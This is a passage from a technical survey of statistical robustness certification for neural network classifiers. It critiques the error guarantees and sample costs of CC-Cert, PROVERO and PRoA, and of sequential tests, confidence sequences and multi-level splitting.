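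The same data can still give a sound certificate. If none of the 6,000 draws has D ≥ h, then none changes the answer, and the exact binomial test applies without any assumption about C. The test then certifies a tolerance of 0.15% at α = 10⁻⁴, or 0.55% at α = 3⁻³⁰.

It also explains why CC-Cert's bounds were smaller than those of the Clopper–Pearson test in the comparison by Pautov and colleagues. After 6,000 draws without a failure, CC-Cert's bound can be below 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.55% for Clopper–Pearson, but it is valid only for networks with C near 1. CC-Cert's bounds depend most on the assumption when the sample contains no failures. Once a failure occurs, CC-Cert's advantage largely disappears, as the example's figures of 15.7% and 0.61% show.

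### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pautov and colleagues compared the share of images that CC-Cert certified with the share that survived a grid attack. This attack tries evenly spaced values of the transformation's parameters, such as the rotation angle, and succeeds if any of them makes the network misclassify the image. For rotations of CIFAR-10 images, CC-Cert certified 64.6% of the images at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, and 73.4% survived the attack.

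These totals are consistent with CC-Cert being sound, but they do not prove it. The attack succeeded on 26.6% of the images, and some of those could be among the 64.6% that CC-Cert certified. Only an image-by-image comparison would rule this out. The attack also tests only a grid of angles, so it can miss a narrow range of bad ones. The 73.4% of images on which it failed is therefore an upper limit on the share that are robust to every angle in the range.

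When scaling was combined with a brightness change, CC-Cert certified more images than survived the attack for plainly trained models, 10.4% against 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 13.4% against 13.0% on MNIST. These percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a test set of 500 images, so the excess would be one image on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST. If both procedures used the same images and parameter ranges, then CC-Cert certified at least that many images for which the attack found a transformation that changes the model's answer.

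Such a case does not prove that the certificate is false, because the bad transformations may be rare enough to be permitted. How plausible this is depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ permits a bad region that covers 1% of the range of each of the two parameters, which a moderately fine grid would hit easily. A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ permits only a region that covers 0.001% of each range, and a grid of 10,000 points would hit a randomly placed region of that size with a probability of about one in a million.

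A false certificate is therefore the more likely explanation at 10⁻¹⁰. Networks tend to fail first at the most extreme transformations, in a corner of the parameter range, and a grid usually includes the corners. Suppose the network fails in a triangle in one corner that extends along 1% of each range. The triangle contains 0.005% of all transformations, and 6,000 random draws miss it 74% of the time. Some draws may land near it, but CC-Cert accepts draws whose output change is very close to the half-gap. Rerunning the affected images with 100,000 draws would almost certainly expose a failure region of this size.

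The excess of one or two images is also too small to estimate how often CC-Cert issues false certificates. It is only the minimum number of false certificates, because uncertified images that survived the attack can offset certified images that failed under it in the totals.

### Later versions of the method

The proceedings record for CC-Cert lists no erratum. Pautov's (2025) lecture slides, *Доказательства в машинном обучении* ("Proofs in Machine Learning"), restate the theorem and mention no correction. They end by discussing whether the assumptions behind proofs in machine learning can be met, but the examples come from a different theorem, about attacks that transfer between models.

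Other researchers still use the method with the original assumption. He and Chen take C to be about 1 and use ten batches of 100 draws to certify a tolerance of 10⁻³. The theorem then gives an error rate of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But a network whose violation probability is just above 10⁻³ produces 1,000 draws without a failure 37% of the time. The exact binomial test would need 6,905 draws without a failure for the same tolerance at an error rate of 0.1%. He and Chen report that their compressed ResNet-18 keeps its answer on 74 of 100 face images as the faces change to a smile, compared with 66 for the uncompressed network. The comparison is still informative because both networks went through the same procedure, but the stated guarantee does not apply to these figures.

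*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026), which Pautov co-wrote, comes closest to a correction. It adapts CC-Cert to classifiers that distinguish real from synthetic speech. The paper notes that the theory assumes C is known, and that the assumption that C is constant across transformations "is generally violated". It makes three relevant changes. It estimates an upper limit for C from the draws and uses that limit in the theorem. It uses one t for all batches, although its error formula does not account for the search over t. Because there are only two classes, it replaces the half-gap lemma with the exact condition that the probability of the original class falls below one half.

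The new estimates confirm that C is often far from 1. For a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, the average error bounds correspond to a C of about 0.3. For simulated room echoes, the theorem's error bound averaged 0.24 over the test clips, despite 20,000 draws per clip. With C = 1, the bound would have been 11⁻²⁰. An average as high as 0.24 requires an estimated C above 11 for at least some clips. The method does not certify such clips, so it detects many cases in which the original assumption would have been wrong.

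The check does not catch a failure that never appears in the sample. On the two-class network above, 20,000 draws miss the failure 13.5% of the time. All the values are then identical, the estimated C is zero, and the check passes. Kushnir and colleagues limit the magnitude of t to 50, so the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, which is still far below the true failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The paper's standard interval for C, McKay's approximation, was also designed for normally distributed data, and e^{tD} can be extremely skewed. For large C the paper recommends the bootstrap, which resamples the observed draws, but resampling identical values cannot produce a failure either. Kushnir and colleagues warn that a wrong C may make the results too conservative, but it can also make the bound too low, as it does in this example.

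Some of their certificates hold without any assumption about C. For the low-pass filter, the method certified 98.3% of clips at a tolerance of 10⁻³ and 97.7% at 10⁻⁵, with α = 10⁻⁶. As with CC-Cert, a certificate at either tolerance implies that none of the 20,000 draws changed the answer. The exact binomial test then bounds the probability of a changed answer at 0.07%, which is enough for the tolerance of 10⁻³. For 10⁻⁵, the test would need 1.4 million draws with no change in the answer.

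CC-Cert acknowledges that when its bound is large, it can be hard to tell whether the estimate is overly conservative or the classifier really does fail often. For clips pitch-shifted by up to six semitones, the average bound was 35%. Counting the changed answers among the same 20,000 draws and applying the exact binomial test would show how much of that figure reflects actual failures.

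## How PROVERO and PRoA decide when to stop sampling

The exact binomial test requires the analyst to fix the number of draws in advance, but the number needed depends on the unknown violation probability. At δ = 5% and α = 10⁻¹⁰, a network that never fails needs 449 draws, while one that fails in 4% of draws needs about 18,000. PROVERO and PRoA, which need only the network's outputs, avoid this choice by sampling in stages and stopping once the result is clear. An ordinary test does not account for this repeated checking, so their guarantees have to.

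### Why stopping at the first good result inflates the error rate

With δ = 5% and α = 5%, the exact binomial test certifies a network after 59 draws with no failures, 93 draws with at most one, or 124 draws with at most two. Each test is valid if the analyst chooses it beforehand. Now suppose the analyst draws 59 samples, continues to 93 and then 124 if the earlier tests do not pass, and certifies the network as soon as one test passes. For a network whose violation probability is just above 5%, the probability of a false certificate rises from 4.8% after the first test to 7.5% after the second and 9.3% after the third.

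Further checks make this worse. A fixed-sample test certifies when the failure count is a certain number of standard deviations below its expected value at p = δ, and this number stays roughly the same as n grows. By the law of the iterated logarithm, if p = δ, the count will eventually fall below its expected value by more than that many standard deviations, however large the number is. An analyst who keeps checking indefinitely will therefore issue a false certificate with probability close to 1 if p is very slightly above δ.

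In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016) simulated the effect with 1,000 random walks whose steps average zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives each walk a 5% chance of being above a certain limit at any one time, but about 25% of the walks crossed that limit at some point in the first 100,000 steps. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) note in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the same problem is common in online experiments, where companies watch the results continuously but apply formulas meant for a single look.

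### PROVERO's sequence of tests

The user chooses a threshold θ, a gap η and an error rate α, and PROVERO tests whether p is at most θ or above θ + η. It limits the number of checks and divides α among them.

Its building block is a test that distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂, for any two numbers θ₁ < θ₂. The test draws

N = ( √(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂) )² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/α′)

samples, where α′ is the error rate of this one test, and compares the observed failure rate with a cutoff between θ₁ and θ₂. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which resemble Hoeffding's inequality but become tighter when failures are rare. A wide interval needs few samples, so PROVERO tries wide intervals first:

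- A proving test uses an interval that ends at θ, starting with (0, θ) and then (θ/2, θ). If the failure rate is below the cutoff, PROVERO returns "Yes".
- A refuting test uses an interval that begins at θ + η, starting with (θ + η, 1) and then halving its length. If the failure rate is above the cutoff, PROVERO returns "No".
- The two kinds alternate, and PROVERO skips any interval no longer than η. If none of these tests settles the matter, a last test on (θ, θ + η) does.

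The number of tests is at most about 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η), where a negative logarithm counts as zero. Each test gets an equal share of α, so by the union bound the probability of an error anywhere in the sequence is at most α. For θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and a network that fails in 30% of draws, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, compared with 55 million for their method of estimating p directly.

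According to the main theorem, PROVERO returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − α if p ≤ θ, and "No" with probability at least 1 − α if p > θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if p is between θ and θ + η, so a "Yes" certifies only that p is at most θ + η.

PROVERO can wrongly return "No" more often than its error limit α allows. Its proof uses a Chernoff bound for observing too many failures that holds only if the excess is no larger than the expected rate, and the widest refuting tests break this condition. With θ = η = 0.1% and α = 1%, the first refuting test draws 17 samples and returns "No" after a single failure. A network with p = 0.1% should get a "Yes" at least 99% of the time, but this test alone rejects it 1.7% of the time. The bound for observing too few failures has no such restriction, so the probability of a false certificate stays within α.

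The tool also sometimes returns "None". Baluta and colleagues report this for under 5% of their MNIST cases and under 2% of their cases on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The cutoffs for "Yes" and "No" coincide in the published pseudocode, so "None" should be impossible, and the implementation presumably differs. A "None" result certifies nothing, so it cannot make the method unsound.

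### What PROVERO certified, and at what cost

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden neurons and on five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons. They tested several noise radii, for a total of 36,971 test cases. The time limit was 600 seconds per MNIST image and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. ERAN, a worst-case verifier, timed out on all the ImageNet networks. On MNIST it left more than half of the images undecided at radii above 0.05, and PROVERO gave a definite verdict in over 95% of the cases that ERAN could not settle. PROVERO had an easier task because its settings allowed a violation probability of up to 0.11%, whereas ERAN tries to prove that no bad input exists.

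PROVERO can also test networks that use randomness internally, as long as the randomness is independent from one run to the next. PixelDP, for example, is a defence that adds noise inside the network and computes its own worst-case radius. For 25 CIFAR-10 images, PROVERO returned "Yes" at five times that radius, with θ = η = 1%. The paper concludes that fewer than 1% of the inputs at that radius are adversarial, but a "Yes" at these settings supports only an upper limit of 2%.

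Baluta and colleagues also looked for the largest radius at which PROVERO returned "Yes" with θ = η = 0.1%. This radius correlated strongly with the smallest perturbation found by two standard attacks, with an average coefficient of 0.86 for the first attack and 0.84 for the second. For one of the ImageNet networks, the correlation with the first attack fell to 0.58. So on these networks, images that are more robust to random noise also tend to be more robust to attacks, although the radii differ.

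PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation, but direct estimation is a baseline that needs many samples. The PixelDP test took 20,753 samples, exactly the total that the formula for N gives for the seven refuting tests and the last test. The proving tests never ran, because with θ = η the interval (0, θ) is too short for PROVERO to use. PROVERO must then run every refuting test before it can return "Yes", even if no sample fails. The exact binomial test certifies the same 2% tolerance, with the same 1% error rate, after 228 samples without a failure.

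The main MNIST setting, with θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, has the same problem. The median number of samples was 83,121, again the number required by the full sequence. The exact test would need 4,185 clean draws to certify 0.11%. At the settings used in these experiments, PROVERO could stop early only to reject a network.

### PRoA's adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality

PRoA lets the analyst stop at any sample size without dividing α among a list of tests. It relies on the adaptive Hoeffding inequality of Zhao and colleagues, which bounds a running sum at all times at once. Let Sₙ be the sum of n independent random quantities with mean zero, each confined to an interval of length 1. For any b > 0,

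P( Sₙ ≥ √( 0.6·n·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + b·n ) for some n ≥ 1 ) ≤ 12e^(−1.8b).

Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed n has √(bn) on the left and e^(−2b) on the right. The new term contains a double logarithm, so when divided by n it grows only from 2.6 at n = 1,000 to 3.0 at n = 1,000,000. The proof divides the sample sizes into blocks, each ending at 1.1 times its starting size. The probability of crossing the limit within the k-th block shrinks like k^(−1.09), which is fast enough for the sum over infinitely many blocks to be finite, and the constant 12 comes from this sum. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a term of this kind is necessary, because no smooth limit that grows more slowly than √(½·n·ln ln n) can work.

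A bound on both tails doubles the constant to 24. Setting 24e^(−1.8b) = α and solving for b gives PRoA's error formula. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed rate after n samples differs from the true rate by at most

r(n) = √( ( 0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8 ) / n )

at every n. An earlier verifier, in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), used the same inequality with the same constants to test whether a program's decisions are fair.

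The rate that PRoA estimates is the probability that a class probability changes by at least the half-gap h, the event that CC-Cert also uses. Let q be this probability and q̂ the observed rate. After each batch of random transformations, PRoA updates q̂ and r(n) and applies three rules:

- If q̂ + r(n) ≤ δ, it certifies the network at this input.
- If q̂ − r(n) > δ, it declares the network not robust.
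- Otherwise it draws another batch, unless it has reached a maximum number of samples, in which case it reports that it cannot verify the network.

The inequality covers every stopping rule, so the batch size and the maximum number of samples do not affect the error rate. The third verdict is essential because, if q equals δ, no amount of sampling is likely to settle which side of δ it lies on, and a forced answer at the maximum would be a guess.

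### What a "not robust" verdict establishes

The network's answer can change only if some class probability changes by at least h, so p ≤ q, and a certificate for q also holds for p. The reverse is not true. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to two classes, so that h = 0.05, and every random change in brightness raises the first probability to 0.7. The answer never changes, so p = 0, but every sample moves the output by 0.15, so q = 1. PRoA declares this network not robust within a few dozen samples.

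Zhang and colleagues' experiments probably show this effect. They compared PRoA with SRC, an earlier method that applies Hoeffding's inequality to random samples, on 500 CIFAR-10 images under changes of brightness and contrast. SRC certified 32 images that PRoA declared not robust. Neither method would make 32 errors by chance at α = 10⁻¹⁰, so the two were most likely counting different events. If SRC counted changed answers, the class probabilities of these images move a lot while the answer stays the same in at least 95% of draws.

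PRoA could easily fix this by counting the draws that change the network's answer, which would estimate p directly from the same samples. The adaptive inequality applies to any event that either happens or does not happen in each draw, and PRoA already runs the network on every transformed image. With this change, both verdicts would be about p, and PRoA could certify some images that it now rejects.

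### Why PRoA needs thousands of samples

Even without any failures, PRoA cannot certify a network until r(n) falls to δ. At δ = 5% and α = 10⁻¹⁰ this takes 6,913 samples:

( 0.6·ln(log₁.₁ 6913 + 1) + ln(24 × 10¹⁰)/1.8 ) / 6913 = (2.72 + 14.56)/6913 ≈ 0.0025 = 0.05².

After 10,000 samples, r(n) is still 4.2 percentage points, so PRoA remains undecided if the observed rate is between about 0.8% and 9%. For a network whose output changes too much in 1% of samples, a fifth of the tolerance, PRoA needs about 10,800 samples.

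Little of this comes from being able to stop at any time. Even with a fixed sample size, Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,606 clean draws here, about ten times the minimum of 449. It assumes only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance, that of a fair coin. An event that occurs in 5% of draws has less than a fifth of that variance, and a rarer event has even less.

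The waste grows as the tolerance δ shrinks. After n clean draws, the uncertainty of a Hoeffding bound is proportional to 1/√n and that of an exact binomial bound to 1/n, so the Hoeffding bound needs samples in proportion to 1/δ² and the binomial bound only in proportion to 1/δ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the same change in rate as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Statisticians have had methods for decades that combine the exact binomial calculation with the freedom to choose when to stop, and such a method would avoid most of PRoA's sampling.

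### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. To certify a tolerance δ with it, the analyst picks a smaller violation probability p₁ that the network might plausibly have, and keeps a running score L that starts at 1. Each draw multiplies L by (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ), slightly more than 1, if the network's answer stays the same, and by p₁/δ, less than 1, if it changes. The test certifies the network as soon as L reaches 1/α.

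The score can be read as the wealth of a gambler who bets that failures are rarer than δ. If p = δ, the game is fair, because the average factor is

δ · p₁/δ + (1 − δ) · (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) = 1.

If p > δ, the average factor is below 1 and the gambler tends to lose. In a fair or losing game, wealth that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α (Ville's inequality). The analyst can therefore check the score after every draw.

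With p₁ = 0, every clean draw multiplies L by 1/(1 − δ), and the test certifies δ = 5% at α = 10⁻¹⁰ after 449 clean draws. No black-box method can do this with fewer draws, but a single failure permanently sets L to zero. With p₁ = 1%, the test needs 559 draws if all are clean, but it can still certify after a failure. If the network really fails in 1% of draws, the test takes about 930 draws on average.

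Wald's test applies directly to PROVERO's task of distinguishing p ≤ θ from p > θ + η. With p₁ = θ = 1%, δ = θ + η = 2% and α = 1%, it certifies a flawless network after 454 draws, whereas PROVERO needs 20,753. A network that fails in exactly 1% of draws takes Wald's test about 1,500 on average. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that PROVERO resembles a sequential sampling plan, and present starting with tests that need few draws as their own contribution. Their experiments compare PROVERO only with direct estimation.

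### Confidence sequences

The weakness of Wald's test is that the analyst has to guess p₁, and a bad guess costs samples. One can avoid the guess by splitting the gambler's initial wealth evenly over all values of p₁ between 0 and 1, which amounts to a uniform prior on the violation probability. After k failures in n draws, the total wealth is an integral with a simple closed form:

L = 1 / ( (n + 1) · b(n, δ, k) ),

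where b(n, δ, k) is the probability of exactly k failures in n draws at failure rate δ. The statistician Herbert Robbins published the resulting bound in 1970, and Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016) turned it into a stopping rule in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*. Sampling ends once

(n + 1) · b(n, δ, k) ≤ α.

The network gets a certificate if the observed failure rate k/n is below δ, and a rejection if it is above.

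The wealth now includes bets on values of p₁ above δ, so the earlier argument that the gambler tends to lose when p > δ no longer applies. Soundness instead follows from running the game for every candidate value of p at once. After each draw, the values whose game has not yet reached a wealth of 1/α form an interval, and the sequence of these intervals is called a confidence sequence. The game for the true p is fair, so with probability at least 1 − α the intervals never exclude the true p. A certificate requires the whole interval to lie below δ, so it can be false only if the interval excludes the true p, which has probability at most α.

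With no failures, the rule becomes (n + 1)(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α. At δ = 5% and α = 10⁻¹⁰, this requires 573 draws, about a twelfth of PRoA's 6,913. If one draw is a failure, the analyst continues to 644 draws.

Other priors reduce the number of samples needed for some networks and increase it for others. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) gives the general form for beta distributions. One of these is Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers the number of clean draws to 522. One of Voráček's two confidence sequences is equivalent to using this prior, although he derives it from a bettor who keeps updating an estimate of p.

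The table compares the number of draws without a failure that each bound needs at α = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Bound | Valid at every sample size | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test | no | 449 | 2,292 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | no | 4,606 | 115,130 |
| PRoA | yes | 6,913 | about 174,700 |
| Binomial, uniform prior | yes | 573 | 3,091 |
| Binomial, Jeffreys' prior | yes | 522 | 2,742 |

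The binomial bound also requires fewer draws when failures occur. A network that fails in 1% of draws is certified as having a failure rate below 5% after about 1,130 draws instead of 10,800. After 10,000 draws, the uniform-prior bound leaves the result undecided only if the observed failure rate is between about 3.4% and 6.7%.

Robbins's bound is still somewhat conservative. For a threshold of 5% and α = 10⁻³, Ding and colleagues computed a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ that their rule wrongly places p below the threshold within the first 50,000 draws. This is less than a twentieth of α. They also built a rule with slightly tighter limits, but it needs a table of limits calculated in advance for each threshold.

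A simpler alternative is to plan a few checks in advance and apply the exact binomial test at each with a share of α. With five checks at α/5, the first can come after 481 clean draws, fewer than either of the two confidence sequences requires. This works well when the analyst has a rough idea of p and a firm upper limit on the number of draws. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a black-box method for checking the optimizations that a compiler makes to a neural network, addresses the same question as PROVERO about θ and θ + η. It can use either planned checks with a corrected α or a confidence sequence. Like PRoA, it reports no verdict if it reaches its maximum number of draws without establishing either answer.

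Voráček measured the savings in randomized smoothing, where certifying an image usually takes 100,000 runs of the network. The task was to decide, at α = 0.001, whether the smoothed network is robust at a given radius. On CIFAR-10, his betting sequence took 531 samples on average at a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 at a radius of 2. An earlier method that checks at four preset sample sizes took 1,976 and 4,623 at the same radii.

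### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested PRoA at a tolerance of 5% against two baselines, SRC and an Agresti–Coull confidence interval. The Agresti–Coull interval uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, so it has no proven error rate, least of all at levels such as 10⁻¹⁰.

The PRoA paper reports certification results for three ResNet-18 networks under seven kinds of functional perturbation, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the ordinarily trained network at α = 10⁻⁴, PRoA certified 32.0% of images under rotations of up to 35°, while SRC certified 24.8%. PRoA certified 67.1% under resizing by up to 30% and 3.4% under Gaussian blur, compared with 49.7% and 3.3% for SRC. A grid search for parameters that cause misclassification left 26.9% of images correctly classified under rotation and 45.4% under resizing. PRoA can certify more images than this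 because it tolerates misclassification in up to 5% of draws.

Lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³⁰ reduced PRoA's share only from 67.1% to 63.3% for resizing and from 32.0% to 30.3% for rotation. A smaller α mainly increases the number of samples needed. At 10⁻³⁰, PRoA needs about 17,200 samples per image even for a flawless network, so these runs must have allowed more than 10,000.

The paper states a maximum number of samples, 10,000, only for the comparison on 500 images described above, which used α = 10⁻¹⁰. PRoA certified 434 of the images, declared the network not robust at 52 and reached the maximum on 14. SRC certified 373, did not certify 45 and gave no result for 82. Of those 82, PRoA certified 69, declared the network not robust at 11 and reached the maximum on 2.

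For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used four pretrained networks, with 4 to 87 million parameters, at α = 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows some of the results. Each triple gives the figures for Agresti–Coull, SRC and PRoA, in that order.

| Network | Perturbation | Images certified (%) | Seconds per image | PRoA samples per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | rotation | 51 / 46 / 54 | 12.8 / 9.7 / 15.8 | 5,820 |
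| ResNetV2-50 | Gaussian blur | 15 / 14 / 17 | 14.2 / 10.4 / 6.7 | 2,420 |
| MobileNetV2 | brightness and contrast | 47 / 54 / 62 | 5.6 / 5.2 / 7.0 | 6,650 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | rotation | 46 / 47 / 49 | 5.1 / 6.3 / 6.3 | 4,970 |
| Vision Transformer | brightness and contrast | 32 / 24 / 34 | 36.8 / 34.2 / 70.7 | 9,950 |

PRoA certified the most images in nearly every test, including those where it counted large output changes as failures even though the answer may not have changed. Under blur, it was faster than both baselines on all four networks, because most blurred images fail so often that PRoA can reject them quickly. It was slower in most other tests, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to error bounds that are too loose for it to decide early.

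Runtimes also varied widely between images. For the Vision Transformer under changes of brightness and contrast, the mean runtime was 71 seconds and the standard deviation was 107, so some images took several times as long as the average. This could not have happened with a maximum of 10,000 samples per image, because the average was already 9,950.

The size of the network hardly affects the number of samples, because the bounds depend only on how often the counted event occurs. It does affect the time per sample, which was about 1 millisecond for MobileNetV2, 2.7 milliseconds for ResNetV2-50 and 7 milliseconds for the Vision Transformer. At ResNetV2-50's speed, the 6,913 samples that PRoA needs for an image without failures take 19 seconds, and the 573 that the uniform-prior bound needs take 1.6 seconds.

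## How multi-level splitting estimates very small failure probabilities

Suppose random noise changes a network's answer with probability p = 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion draws. After n draws, the observed failure rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), so estimating p to within 10% takes 10¹¹ draws, or more than three years at one millisecond per draw. Without assumptions about the network, a black-box certificate for a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ at α = 10⁻⁴ takes at least 9.2 billion draws, or 107 days at the same speed.

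Multi-level splitting needs far fewer draws because it moves in stages towards inputs with lower margins, on the assumption that these lead to the failures. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 for particle transmission problems, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version, adaptive multi-level splitting, to neural networks.

### A chain of falling margins

Take a series of levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0. An input whose margin is at or below zero is also below all the earlier levels, so

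p = P( g ≤ L₁ ) · P( g ≤ L₂ | g ≤ L₁ ) · … · P( g ≤ 0 | g ≤ L_{K−1} ).

(Ties count as failures here, which makes no difference if the margin has a continuous distribution.) Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁹, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1. The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N noisy inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level so that 10% of the samples have margins at or below it, and discard the rest. If this level would be zero or lower, set it to zero, record the fraction of samples at or below zero, and stop.
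3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N samples again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of M steps, then return to step 2.

The walk is necessary because the copies duplicate existing inputs. Each step proposes a small random move. With uniform noise, the copy moves if the new input is within the noise radius and its margin is at or below the current level, and otherwise stays where it is. A move from one permitted input to another is as likely as the reverse move, so the walk preserves the noise distribution restricted to margins at or below the current level. After enough steps, the copies spread over the whole restricted region and no longer depend on where they started.

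If the network never fails, the levels never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a cutoff and return an estimate of zero. In one experiment the cutoff was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

As an example, take the earlier linear margin with a smaller constant,

g = 3.4 + z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀,

and uniform noise of radius 0.1. The true violation probability is about 1.06 × 10⁻⁹. With N = 10,000, the first eight levels fall near 2.66, 2.06, 1.62, 1.26, 0.96, 0.68, 0.43 and 0.21. Of the samples below 0.21, about 10.6% have a margin at or below zero, so the estimate is

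0.1⁸ × 0.106 = 1.06 × 10⁻⁹.

With M = 1,000 steps per walk, this takes about 80 million network runs. If all the samples were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The nine factors together would have a relative variance of about 0.0081, so the relative standard error would be 9%. Direct sampling would need over 1,000 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

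### Agreement with direct sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small collision-detection network with six inputs. A worst-case verifier had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. For inputs drawn uniformly from the region that each property covers, splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws missed the eight rarest violations. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling. The two methods agreed closely on properties with violation probabilities above about 10⁻⁶·⁵, where direct sampling was accurate. Keeping 25% or 50% of the samples at each level instead of 10% made the estimates more biased.

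The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests used a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and noise drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball. The splitting estimates matched those from 5 billion direct draws at noise radii large enough for direct sampling to work. On MNIST, walks of 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and walks of 1,000 steps gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input coordinates and needed longer walks. The largest network tested was a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Splitting with 300 samples took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with 5 million direct draws, which took an hour.

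These comparisons cover only a small part of the range. Direct sampling has a relative error of 10% at p = 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 5 billion draws, and at p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 5 million. There is no comparable check on estimates below these probabilities, down to the cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Webb and colleagues used that cutoff when they tracked a convolutional MNIST network during training for worst-case robustness at radius 0.1. The median violation probability fell at radius 0.2, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

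### Why a small estimate is not a certificate

The walks can miss a failure region surrounded by high margins. Suppose such a region contains 10⁻⁶ of the noise and no walk enters it from outside. In 99% of runs, all 10,000 initial draws miss it, and the estimate covers only the failures elsewhere, which have a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹². In the other 1%, one draw lands in the region, its copies replace the rest of the sample within four levels, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁴. The average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, which is correct, so an unbiased estimate can be far too low in 99% of runs.

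Repeating the run may not reveal the problem. Webb and colleagues plot error bars from 30 runs, and most of the bars are barely visible. But there is a 74% chance that all 30 runs would miss this region and give similar wrong estimates.

The 9% standard error in the example also depends on ideal conditions. The estimate is unbiased if each level's samples come from exactly the right conditional distribution and the margin has a continuous distribution. In practice, the walks have finite length, so copies of the same survivor remain similar and the true error is larger. The number of steps needed depends on the network, and Webb and colleagues give no bound on it.

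Without assumptions, 80 million runs could at best certify a tolerance of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 10⁻⁴. The 10,000 initial samples support a valid certificate because they are independent draws from the noise. If none of them changes the answer, the exact binomial test certifies a tolerance of 0.092%. A positive splitting estimate also proves that failures exist, since the method has found some.

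### A test based on the last particle

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a test with a stated error rate. Their algorithm discards only one sample at a time, the one with the highest margin, and replaces it with a copy of another sample. A random walk of t steps then moves the copy while keeping its margin below that of the discarded sample.

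Suppose every replacement is an independent draw from the correct conditional distribution. The probability of falling below the highest of N margins is then distributed like the largest of N uniform random numbers. The negative logarithm of this probability has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. These logarithms add up from one discard to the next, so the number of discards before all N samples are failures has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

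The test certifies δ if the first m discarded samples all leave the network's answer unchanged. Its error rate is at most

P( Poisson( N ln(1/δ) ) ≥ m ),

and the user chooses m to bring this down to α. For N = 2, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, the mean is 46 and m is 64. With 40 steps per walk, the test takes about 2,560 network runs, whereas the exact binomial test needs 46 billion. Using only two samples makes the test cautious under the ideal assumptions: a network with p = 10⁻¹⁴ passes only about half the time. With N = 20 and m = 512, a network with p = 8 × 10⁻¹² passes about as often.

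The error rate is not valid for real walks of fixed length. Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as t grows, if the density of the proposed moves has a positive lower bound, but this does not give a value of t that works for every network. For example, a flawless network, which the test always certifies, can be changed so that it fails in a region containing 10⁻⁴ of the noise. By the earlier argument about black-box methods, there is a region of this size that 2,560 runs miss about 77% of the time. When they miss it, the test certifies the network at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, although its stated error rate is 1%.

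Tit and colleagues compared their test with a complete worst-case verifier on 225 ACAS Xu cases, using N = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier proved and nine that the verifier rejected, with the same decisions in ten repeated runs. They attribute the nine to failures with a probability below δ. That explanation is hard to believe with only five inputs. A box that holds 10⁻⁵⁰ of a five-dimensional region must cover 10⁻¹⁰ or less of the range in at least one dimension, which is much finer than the resolution of about 10⁻⁷ of the single-precision numbers common in neural networks. More likely, the walks missed a larger failure region, or the verifier's counterexamples were within its numerical tolerance.

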